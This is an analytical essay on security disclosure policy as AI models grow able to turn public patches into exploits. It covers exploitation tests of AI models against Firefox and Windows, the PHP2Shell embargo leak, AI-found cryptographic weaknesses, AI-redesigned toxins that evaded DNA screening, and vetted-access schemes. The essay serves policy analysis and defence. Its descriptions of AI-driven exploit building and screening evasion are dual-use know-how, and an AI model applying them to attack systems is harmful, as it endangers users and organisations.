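These times somewhat overstate the model's speed, because they come from the fastest of three attempts at each stage. The test also used the JavaScript engine on its own. The researchers chose the engine because it is the usual way into a browser, so its defences still matter. But in the full browser, an attacker with any of the eight exploits would have to get past further defences before reaching a user's files or taking over the laptop.

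The Windows test was harder in one respect, since Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. The models had to work from the compiled programs and a short public notice about each flaw. Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. An attacker who already had an ordinary account on a machine could use any of them to take full control of it. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200. ItPreview produced exploits that took full control for eight, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced an exploit of this kind.

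Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may delay the wrong ones. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes a case outside the laboratory. Microsoft patched a flaw in its SharePoint server in May 2026 and judged exploitation less likely, but on 1 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as under attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. The 13 crashes out of 14 are more worrying than this single case, which proves little about a system that rates likelihoods.

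Mythos Preview failed to exploit ten of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so Project Zero's assumption of zero delay was wrong for more than half of the patches in June. The assumption was probably more accurate by November, when stronger models were in use, but "an hour" is not a safe estimate for every patch.

### The same job with an open-weight model

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but no company can control who uses GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the results of a test by the research group Epoch AI of GLM 5.3 against the full Firefox browser. For all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it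 to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It used only information that was public when each version came out.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report, adds that the model worked without help after an opening instruction. Mozilla describes its security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, but the model still identified the relevant ones. The result is stronger than Anthropic's because Mythos Preview was given the right patch at the start and was not tested against the whole browser.

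But every attack on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the patch. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack of this kind should be harder. The group also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, all of which failed. It spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, much of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic copy of the browser's surroundings that was cut off from the internet. An attacker might be able to skip some of that work, so a first attack would probably cost somewhere between the two figures.

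None of the companies through which Epoch AI ran the model blocked the work. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were half a year earlier. A company that restricts its newest model can keep that model's extra ability from attackers for a while, but it can't stop them from using an older one to read patches.

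### An illustration: how many days does secrecy save?

A simple model with invented assumptions helps show when withholding details is worthwhile. Suppose a patch comes out on day 0 and the share of machines without it falls by the same proportion every day. After t days that share is e^(-t/τ), where τ is the average number of days a machine waits for the patch.

Suppose also that attackers would have an exploit on day 0 if the finder published everything, and that withholding the details delays them by D days. During that time, the unpatched machines are safe from this attack. Adding up the unpatched share from day 0 to day D gives the exposure avoided, in days per machine:

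τ(1 − e^(−D/τ))

Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically offers a patch to 90% of a company's machines within seven days. If they all installed it immediately, e^(−7/τ) would equal 0.1, which makes τ about 3 days. The table compares this with equipment that waits a year on average and with a threat that has no countermeasure at all:

| Case | τ | D | Exposure avoided |
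|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automatic updates | 3 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| Fast automatic updates | 3 days | 1 hour | 0.04 days |
| Slow equipment | 365 days | 30 days | 29 days |
| Slow equipment | 365 days | 1 hour | 0.04 days |
| No countermeasure | No limit | 30 days | 30 days |

A month of secrecy saves the average machine on fast updates three days of exposure, which is nearly all the exposure it would have had with no delay. A one-week delay already saves 2.7 of those days, so the rest of Anthropic's 30-day wait mainly protects people whose machines update more slowly.

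When secrecy delays attackers by only an hour, it reduces exposure by about an hour, however long patching takes. A hospital scanner that waits a year for a patch is at far greater risk than a phone, but hiding the details for an hour helps both equally little. In that case, it makes more sense to put effort into faster patching than into secrecy.

The June results suggest a rough way to settle the disagreement between Anthropic and Project Zero. If attackers needed an hour for the eight Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, and 30 days for the other ten, withholding details would save about 1.7 days per machine on fast updates. That is worthwhile if withholding them has no drawbacks. The saving will shrink as models learn to exploit more of the ten, which will give Anthropic less reason to keep its waiting period.

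### Vaccines are slower

A new pathogen starts in the bottom row of the table. The Covid vaccines were unusually fast by historical standards, yet almost 11 months passed between Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain authorising the first fully tested vaccine that December. Giving half the world's people a full course took roughly another year. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, scientists had known about HIV for 37 years and there was still no vaccine. By comparison, Google says it takes one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a Chrome security fix, not counting the wait for users to restart the browser.

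If no vaccine were available for 11 months, delaying an attacker by 30 days would shorten the time they had to attack before a vaccine arrived by the full 30 days. A longer delay would shorten it further, and is more likely in biology than in software because reconstructing a withheld method takes laboratory work as well as computing. An attacker can also learn much less from a vaccine than from a patch, and after studying how the vaccine works would still have to obtain the virus.

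Much of this benefit disappears if secrecy slows the defenders too. Suppose that withholding a virus's mutations delays both an attack and the vaccine by 30 days. People then face the threat for just as long. NSABB's plan for the H5N1 papers had this problem because it included no way to get the mutations to health agencies.

### What the formula leaves out

Real patching does not follow such a smooth curve. With τ at three days, fewer than one machine in 20,000 would still lack the patch after a month, but some real devices never get one. The Windows figure is also too optimistic, because a machine that has received a patch may not have restarted to apply it. Autopatch forces a restart only on day 11. If 90% of machines were protected by day 11 rather than day seven, τ would be nearly five days.

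The formula also assumes that all attackers depend on the published details. Some may have known about the flaw before the patch or found it independently, and withholding the details has no effect on them.

It also assumes that withholding technical details does not harm defenders. Defenders use those details to check whether an attack has already happened and to decide which patches are urgent. Suppose that administrators who do not know how serious a flaw is take an extra day to patch it. If attackers needed only an hour to work out the flaw themselves, secrecy would delay attacks by an hour but leave each machine unpatched for about a day longer.

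The harm from a day of exposure varies, since one unpatched machine may hold a family's photographs and another may run a hospital ward. When an attack spreads by itself, even a short exposure can be enough for a disaster. A virus released once can infect people who were nowhere near the release, and a few copies of a program like WannaCry can reach thousands of machines. This strengthens the case for secrecy about pathogens, because an average saving of 30 days doesn't measure the chance of preventing the release altogether.

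For open-source software, the formula's largest omission is the time before day 0, when users can first install the patch. Attackers could read the Firefox fixes a median of 19 days before that. If they had an exploit within an hour, the average user on fast updates would be exposed for about 22 days, 19 before the release and three after it. Keeping the fix out of the public code until release day would cut that exposure by 19 days, while withholding a written explanation of the flaw would cut it by an hour.

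Ament and colleagues recommend this, and also moving fixes from test versions to the public release more quickly. Private fixes have a drawback for open-source projects, whose outside contributors normally check each other's changes in public. A project could limit this drawback by hiding only its security fixes, and only for the few days it needs to test them.

Faster releases help even without secrecy. If fixes were ready at random times and needed no further testing, they would wait three and a half days on average for a weekly release, and less than two days with two releases a week. Google is testing twice-weekly Chrome releases and developing a way to apply most updates without a full restart. But GLM 5.3 needed as little as 12 hours for Firefox, so even two releases a week would leave a gap attackers could use.

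## Flaws that take months or years to fix

Faster releases help only once somebody has written a fix. In open-source software that person is often a volunteer, and since the spring of 2026 AI models have found flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them. Some fixes never reach the vulnerable machines, and a broken encryption method may take a decade to replace. In these cases software is more like biology, where countermeasures come late or not at all.

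### 6,202 serious flaws and 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic knew of patches for only 75 of the serious ones.

Most of the gap consists of flaws still waiting for human review. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202, or 28%. For each one, they have to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report that the maintainers can act on. Anthropic does this because maintainers already get a flood of poor AI-written reports. Few of the 1,752 were false alarms, since 1,587 were real.

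Anthropic also had a backlog of 827 confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported, on top of the 530 high or critical flaws it had. It sent up to 175 of those 530 reports unchecked because some maintainers preferred that. Other maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Anthropic noted that the 90-day window was still in its early days and that its count misses fixes released without an announcement, but it also accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. It reported an average patch time of two weeks, which presumably covers only flaws that have already been patched and so doesn't yet include the slowest cases. The extensions that the company granted in November show that some cases were slow.

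Organisations that pay people to fix their own code do far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though many may have been minor.

A deadline can't make up for a shortage of maintainers. Suppose two volunteers can fix four serious flaws a month and receive 40 reports on the same day. When a 90-day deadline expires, they have fixed 12, and the finder publishes the other 28 with no patch available. Under Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, they would have fixed four, or about six with the 14-day extension. The finder could instead send four reports a month, so that each flaw is fixed before its deadline, but then the volunteers wouldn't learn of the last four for nine months. Sending a tested fix with each report, or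 paying for a third maintainer, would help more.

The people who maintain PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, have more help than most maintainers. Even so, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of that team, describes it as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announced that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of them, had hired an extra developer because AI tools had brought in so many reports. The new developer was to handle only reports that did not count as security vulnerabilities. Between July and late October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

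### A secret shared by a hundred companies

In the same months, the team was working on two critical flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. They were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request uses.

A developer, not an AI, noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew a way to attack the flaw, and every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to the many outside extensions that plug into PHP. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't reach one, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called this "a structural failure". Secrecy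 probably helped the failure last, since no outsider had set a deadline.

Outside audits in 2026 changed that. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, and Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports on the affair, supply most of the other dates:

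| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| 25 September | The team opens its proposed fix |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software security company, finds the flaw for itself |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 18 October | The team finishes the fix |
| 20 October | Word leaks |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed software |
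| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix |

The repair touched 390 files and took 71 days, which was within the customary 90 days but too long for the new deadlines. Project Zero's 30-day rule for 2028 would have made the flaw public on 10 September, 15 days before the team opened its proposed fix. Anthropic's 2027 rule, with the extension, would have run out on 24 September, one day before the proposed fix was opened. A tighter deadline would probably not have sped up the work, because the foundation had already made the fix its top priority and people were working weekends. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that the October fix had been incomplete, so even 71 days was not quite enough.

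Close to 100 companies knew about the flaws in advance, so that they could have updates ready when PHP released its own, which was due to happen on Thursday 22 October. On the Tuesday, an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News and soon came down, but screenshots survived. The security company watchTowr then confirmed the rumour and gave the flaws' reference numbers. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that Calif published a video of its own exploit by mistake, and that the PHP Foundation believed this helped others to develop attacks. One person who broke the embargo told Tom's Hardware that they hadn't known there was one (*Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

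PHP brought the release forward by a day, but could not go faster because companies that distribute PHP were still packaging the fix. Until the release, website owners had to act on rumours. Daubois found that the most widely repeated advice, to switch off one setting, protected against only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he read included the temporary measure that PHP's own notice listed first. In one respect, then, a leak midway through an embargo is worse than either full secrecy or full publication, because it gives attackers a useful hint and leaves defenders with bad instructions.

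Chainguard published the php2shell flaw before the official release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) relays the account of the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. One of the original researchers had told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company used a leading AI model with a basic prompt to search PHP and found the flaw. Lorenc later decided to publish early because the flaw had been so easy to find, much was already public, and other vendors had reported attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those vendors had seen only people probing and failing.

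Barnes thought Lorenc was wrong, and Barnes has the better argument. Anyone could compare Chainguard's fixed version with the old one to find the flaw, and for six hours most PHP users had no patch to install. Somebody is always probing popular software, so an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last. But Lorenc was right about how little protection the embargo still gave. Amazon had recorded its first attempted attack four days before the release, and several more began around 02:00 UTC on the last day, before Chainguard published anything. It is still unclear how the first attacker learned of the flaw.

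### The attacks that followed

On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could patch them. The hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network. The attempted attacks were numerous but nearly all failed:

- By 26 October, decoy servers run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.
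- By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts on that company's own sensors. Two succeeded, both from the same address.
- A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins to a decoy, which he had set up to be unusually easy to attack.

The most serious confirmed case was small. The security company Dream found signs of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second flaw. Some of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks had also linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later.

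The success rate is low partly because the attack depends on luck. Two requests must reach the same part of a server's memory in the right state, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep disturbing it. Another reason may be that the people with good exploits kept them private. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his company's exploit was good enough to work on ordinary servers under load, and the cloud security company Wiz knew of others. A week after the patch, Wiz had still seen no public exploit that worked against servers in general. Withholding the exploit therefore probably gave defenders at least a few more days to deal with PHP2Shell, unlike the browser flaws that Mythos Preview exploited within hours.

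PHP also tested the opposite policy without meaning to. Two days after the release, a third flaw became public with no fix available. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the foundation left it for a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. The fix came in mid-November. The delay was defensible because the 390-file emergency fix had just shown how easily a rushed repair can miss something, and a second emergency would have exhausted the same few people.

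Shortly before October, Lambert had argued that publicly releasing a model as strong as Mythos Preview would have been more or less fine. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after PHP2Shell, he largely kept to that view, though he was nervous about it. The limited damage supports him, but he was writing on 30 October, when a great many servers had not yet installed the patch.

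### Equipment that nobody updates

Cisco's researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. PHP's maintainers fixed only versions 8.2 and later, because they no longer support older ones. Greig reported an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 were running unsupported versions. Only 85,000 had been running the latest release before the emergency, so unsupported machines outnumbered fully updated ones by about nine to one. Servers that announce their version may be worse maintained than the rest, which would exaggerate the ratio.

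Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that 24 of the machines attackers had taken over were firewalls, which are meant to keep attackers out of a network. A firewall's owner may not know that it contains PHP, and usually can't install PHP's patch directly. The maker has to include the patch in its own update, which the owner then has to install.

Hospitals and factories have the same problem, but it is harder to fix there. The FBI warned in September 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, much longer than most software makers support a product. When Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 7 in 2020, Palo Alto Networks found that 83% of the medical imaging devices in its survey were running an unsupported operating system. A hospital can't simply install a newer one, because the manufacturer has to check that the scanner still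 gives correct results. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but the old scanners are still in use. An industrial controller that runs a chemical process may be updatable only when the plant shuts down for maintenance, which can be a year or more away.

If half of all machines never receive a patch, the exposure formula implies that using secrecy to keep attackers away for 30 days reduces exposure by at least 15 days per machine on average, compared with three days for computers that update quickly. But the unpatched half is just as vulnerable on day 31, so the delay is worth having only if the owners use it to replace those machines or disconnect them from the internet. To do that, they need to know that they have a problem.

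Keeping a flaw secret until old devices are fixed is also hard. An old hospital scanner often runs the same code as a phone or a web server, so patching the phone shows attackers the flaw in the scanner. A flaw in a controller's own software is an exception, because no other product shares that code. The controller's maker may have only a few hundred customers and can write to each of them privately, so a year of silence could be reasonable. For all other flaws, early instructions on how to isolate a device help a hospital more than a longer embargo.

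### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Flaws in cryptography can take even longer to fix. A cryptographic algorithm is a method for scrambling data or proving who sent it, and thousands of products use the same few algorithms. If a product implements one badly, its maker can issue a patch, but nobody can patch an algorithm that is itself weak. Everyone has to switch to another one, and a browser can't switch until the websites it connects to have switched too.

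Replacing a flawed hash function can take more than a decade. SHA-1 is an older hash function like the one Anthropic used for its commitments. In 2005, Chinese researchers published an attack on it that required far too much computation to carry out at the time. The main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 in website certificates in 2017, the year another team produced the first practical break. Researchers broke SHA-1's predecessor, MD5, in 2004, and eight years later the spying program Flame used the weakness to pass itself off as genuine Microsoft software.

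In July 2026, Anthropic's models found weaknesses in several more algorithms. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* mentions weaknesses in candidates for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and in cut-down versions of AES, the most widely used cipher. A cut-down version scrambles the data fewer times than full AES, so breaking it helps measure how much safety margin AES has left but does not break AES itself. The findings did not compromise any system in use.

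The next findings were more serious. On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may not conflict, because an attack that only two companies know about could seriously threaten secrets that have to last 20 years without putting the public in immediate danger.

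The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that announced no pause. The companies said researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks. They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods.

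The companies advised moving faster to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are based on different mathematics. Both had planned to switch in several years and now aim to do so in the first half of 2027. Even rich software companies that know exactly what is wrong need months. A bank, a passport office or a maker of car keys will take much longer.

Even a quick change comes too late for some data. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Switching to a new algorithm protects future messages but not the ones already recorded. In this respect a weak algorithm is more like a released biological virus, which can't be recalled, than a browser flaw, which an update can fix.

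### Whether biology's rules fit better

The 90-day custom doesn't suit a broken algorithm because it has no maker to pressure. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods after 90 days, almost everyone, probably including the two companies, would still have been using the old cryptography.

They instead did something very close to what NSABB first advised for the H5N1 papers, which was to publish the conclusion and withhold the method. This has a better chance of working now because defenders can apply the same remedy whatever the details are, whereas a health agency testing dead birds needed the list of mutations. The redaction still leaks a little. The post-quantum standards replace a small number of older cryptographic methods, so an attacker with a capable model can infer roughly where to look from the advice to adopt them.

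A review board would also suit these findings, although it would be far too slow for ordinary exploits. Serious weaknesses in standard algorithms are rare, as dangerous manuscripts were for NSABB, and a review of 30 or even 90 days adds little delay when the repair takes years. Choosing the board's members would be harder. The NSA protects American secrets but also reads other countries', and a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for that. Biology had a milder conflict of this kind, because NIH funded risky research and also paid for the board that advised on it. Other governments and their banks use the same algorithms, so they deserve a say as much as the countries that supplied the flu samples did. A board with cryptographers from several countries would be easier to trust than a private arrangement between two companies and one government.

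Such a board could check some claims without learning the method. If a company says it can break a cipher in practice, an outsider can encrypt a message and ask the company to read it. Arnon's team had no comparable way to show that its toxin resisted treatment without handing over the strain. The cipher test doesn't work, though, if the discovery only reduces the effort an attack would take in theory, and the public can't tell whether the December findings are practical or theoretical.

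Biology's strictest rule, a ban on the research itself, fits much less well. In an essay that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such findings carefully but not for slowing the research. Nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The ferret-adapted H5N1 virus might never have existed without the research, but the December weaknesses were there before anyone looked, and stopping the search would leave them for others to find.

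The NSA's request still has some merit. Quantum computers had already given people a reason to leave the old algorithms, so each new attack adds less warning than it otherwise would. Everyone who learns the method could also leak it, as the PHP embargo showed. Limiting who works on the details is a sensible response to that risk, but stopping the work is sensible only if the NSA has grounds to believe that nobody else is close.

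A deadline would still be useful if it were for retiring the old algorithm rather than for publishing the attack. Twelve years of published research was not enough to get SHA-1 off the web. Many websites replaced it only after browser makers announced when their browsers would start showing warnings and, later, refuse to connect. A similar deadline for the algorithms affected now would put pressure on every website and bank at once, without anyone having to reveal the attack.

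## Giving withheld material to vetted people

Until the old algorithms are gone, cryptographers outside Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA may need to know what is wrong with them, if only to decide which systems to replace first. Vetted access would give these cryptographers the details without making them public. Somebody checks who each person is and why they want the material before handing it over. NSABB's plan for the H5N1 papers failed because nobody had such a scheme ready for papers. Biology already had one for dangerous organisms, and has since gained one for a paper.

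### Who may handle anthrax

In 1995 a white supremacist in Ohio, Larry Wayne Harris, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. He had claimed to run a laboratory, and the supplier did not have to check. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to the people who work with those agents.

A US laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks for grounds for refusal, including a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use and citizenship of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, accept inspections and get permission before sending a sample elsewhere.

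These checks would probably not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist the FBI blames for the anthrax letters. His job was to work with anthrax, and he kept doing it for years after the checks began. He died in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access and monitor them for worrying behaviour afterwards.

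The system controls samples and some genetic material, but not knowledge. Nobody needs the FBI's approval to read a paper about anthrax.

### Toxins rewritten to pass screening

Companies that make DNA to order often check orders against the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing a case study for an AI safety workshop at the University of Washington. With David Baker, a protein designer there, they used AI to redesign ricin, a poison from castor beans. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that they sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed the screening.

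A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes. Researchers used the AI tools to change much of the ricin chain while trying to preserve its shape, so the result might still be poisonous even though its amino acid sequence no longer looked like ricin's. Microsoft called the work the Paraphrase Project for this reason.

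Jacob Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies wrote one of the screening programs. When he gave it 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin, it caught almost none. The program looked for long stretches of DNA that matched a known toxin, and the modified versions had none. But the AI had mostly kept the structurally important parts, so the program could look for those instead.

At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper. The researchers decided to treat the problem as a zero-day and tell the people who could fix it before anyone else. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. While the companies repaired their software, Horvitz and Wittmann acted as attackers and sent them new sequences to classify.

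Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025, once the fixes were in wide use. They report that the fixes greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original toxin. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

The Paraphrase Project shows that coordinated disclosure can work in biology, but the flaw could be patched only because it was in software. The patch didn't make ricin less poisonous, and an attacker could still look for a company that doesn't screen its orders. The work also took ten months, which is a long time by software standards. Project Zero's 90-day rule would have made the problem public about seven months before the work was finished.

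### A paper with a locked appendix

The researchers then spent weeks asking government agencies and biosecurity experts what they should publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could build on the work, and some wanted more withheld. Science rejected the first version because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. The journal editors' 2003 statement had left this conflict between withholding details and allowing reproduction unresolved.

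The solution was to publish the paper and give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Anyone who wants them goes through these steps:

1. The researcher gives IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and the intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
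3. The researcher signs an agreement written for that case, including a promise of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS releases the material. It has several tiers of hazard, from harmless summaries up to the working software.

The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and let another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Stephen Arnon's team had no rule for declassifying the botulinum sequence, which became public when other scientists published it. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely. The team believes no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before.

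The IBBIS scheme provides most of what the Geneva group could not find in 2012. The endowment is also a good idea because a funder can cut an annual grant but has much less power over an endowment it has already paid.

The scheme offers modest protection. The researchers made their toxins with open-source AI tools, so a skilled attacker could make similar ones without applying to IBBIS. Access to the locked files would mainly save that attacker time.

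### Locking up the training data

IBBIS decides who can get one project's files. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in *Science* a general system modelled on the safety levels that biologists use for laboratories. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises the proposal, in which five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, would sort biological datasets by how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Each level would add controls to those of the level below.

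Most data would stay open. The controls would apply mainly to new virology data, especially results that link a change in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. The proposal depends on AI models performing poorly on kinds of data missing from their training, and there is some evidence that they do. ESM3, a protein model, did much worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, showed a similar weakness when its training data lacked viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

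Controls on new data can't restrict data that is already public. They could also slow the response to an epidemic, when laboratories need to share the restricted results within days, a problem the proposal acknowledges. Such a system would need an emergency route tested in advance.

A companion proposal from the non-profit NTI covers the AI tools instead of the data. It sorts the tools into four risk levels, with checks on users that increase with the risk, from none to documents about each project. It also favours letting people use a risky tool over the internet instead of downloading it, so that the developer can monitor its use. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, raises the practical objection that universities reward researchers for releasing code and models openly, but few would give the same credit for running an access scheme that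 costs money every year.

### Applying to Anthropic

AI companies already let people use restricted models over the internet without downloading them. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 selected partners. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it could use the restricted model, Mythos Preview.

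Selecting partners one at a time works for 200 organisations, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need such tools. By comparison, only 200 to 300 US institutions have been registered to hold dangerous pathogens in recent years. Anthropic now has an application system, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes its three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
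|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Writing exploits, simulated attacks with permission | The same for systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now often longer | None |

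All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that depend on the tier. An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant also describe their security work.

Red Team applicants also need a record in the field. A testing firm can cite a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can supply a recent redacted report or client reference. The organisation must also state that it runs background checks, uses its own devices and controls its outgoing network traffic.

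Such a statement is weaker than an inspection, which a pathogen laboratory may face. But Anthropic can enforce some of its rules with software. A digital key for Defense Access expires within seven days, and if a Red Team customer exceeds its limit of 75 users, all of them lose access until the number falls.

Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and people review conversations that its automatic systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

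### Blue, Red and one more approval

OpenAI moved towards this approach in April 2026, when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them. Daybreak Blue and Red followed in August.

An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be an adult with a paid account, verify their identity, and own a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer route:

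1. The company fills in a form about its security work.
2. Persona, an identity-checking firm, verifies that the business is real.
3. OpenAI checks whether the company is suitable and approves it for Blue, Red, both or neither.
4. The company's administrator switches on access for particular staff or projects.
5. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, each user then has to turn Daybreak on before making a request.

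OpenAI suggests testing the new access by asking the model for a proof of concept for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. If the model refuses, the access may be set up incorrectly, although it still refuses some requests from approved users.

Customers with Red approval can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval, though Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to extend it to all Red customers eventually. By default, customers who connect their own programs to GPT-6 Cyber must do so from internet addresses they have registered, so a stolen key won't work from any other address.

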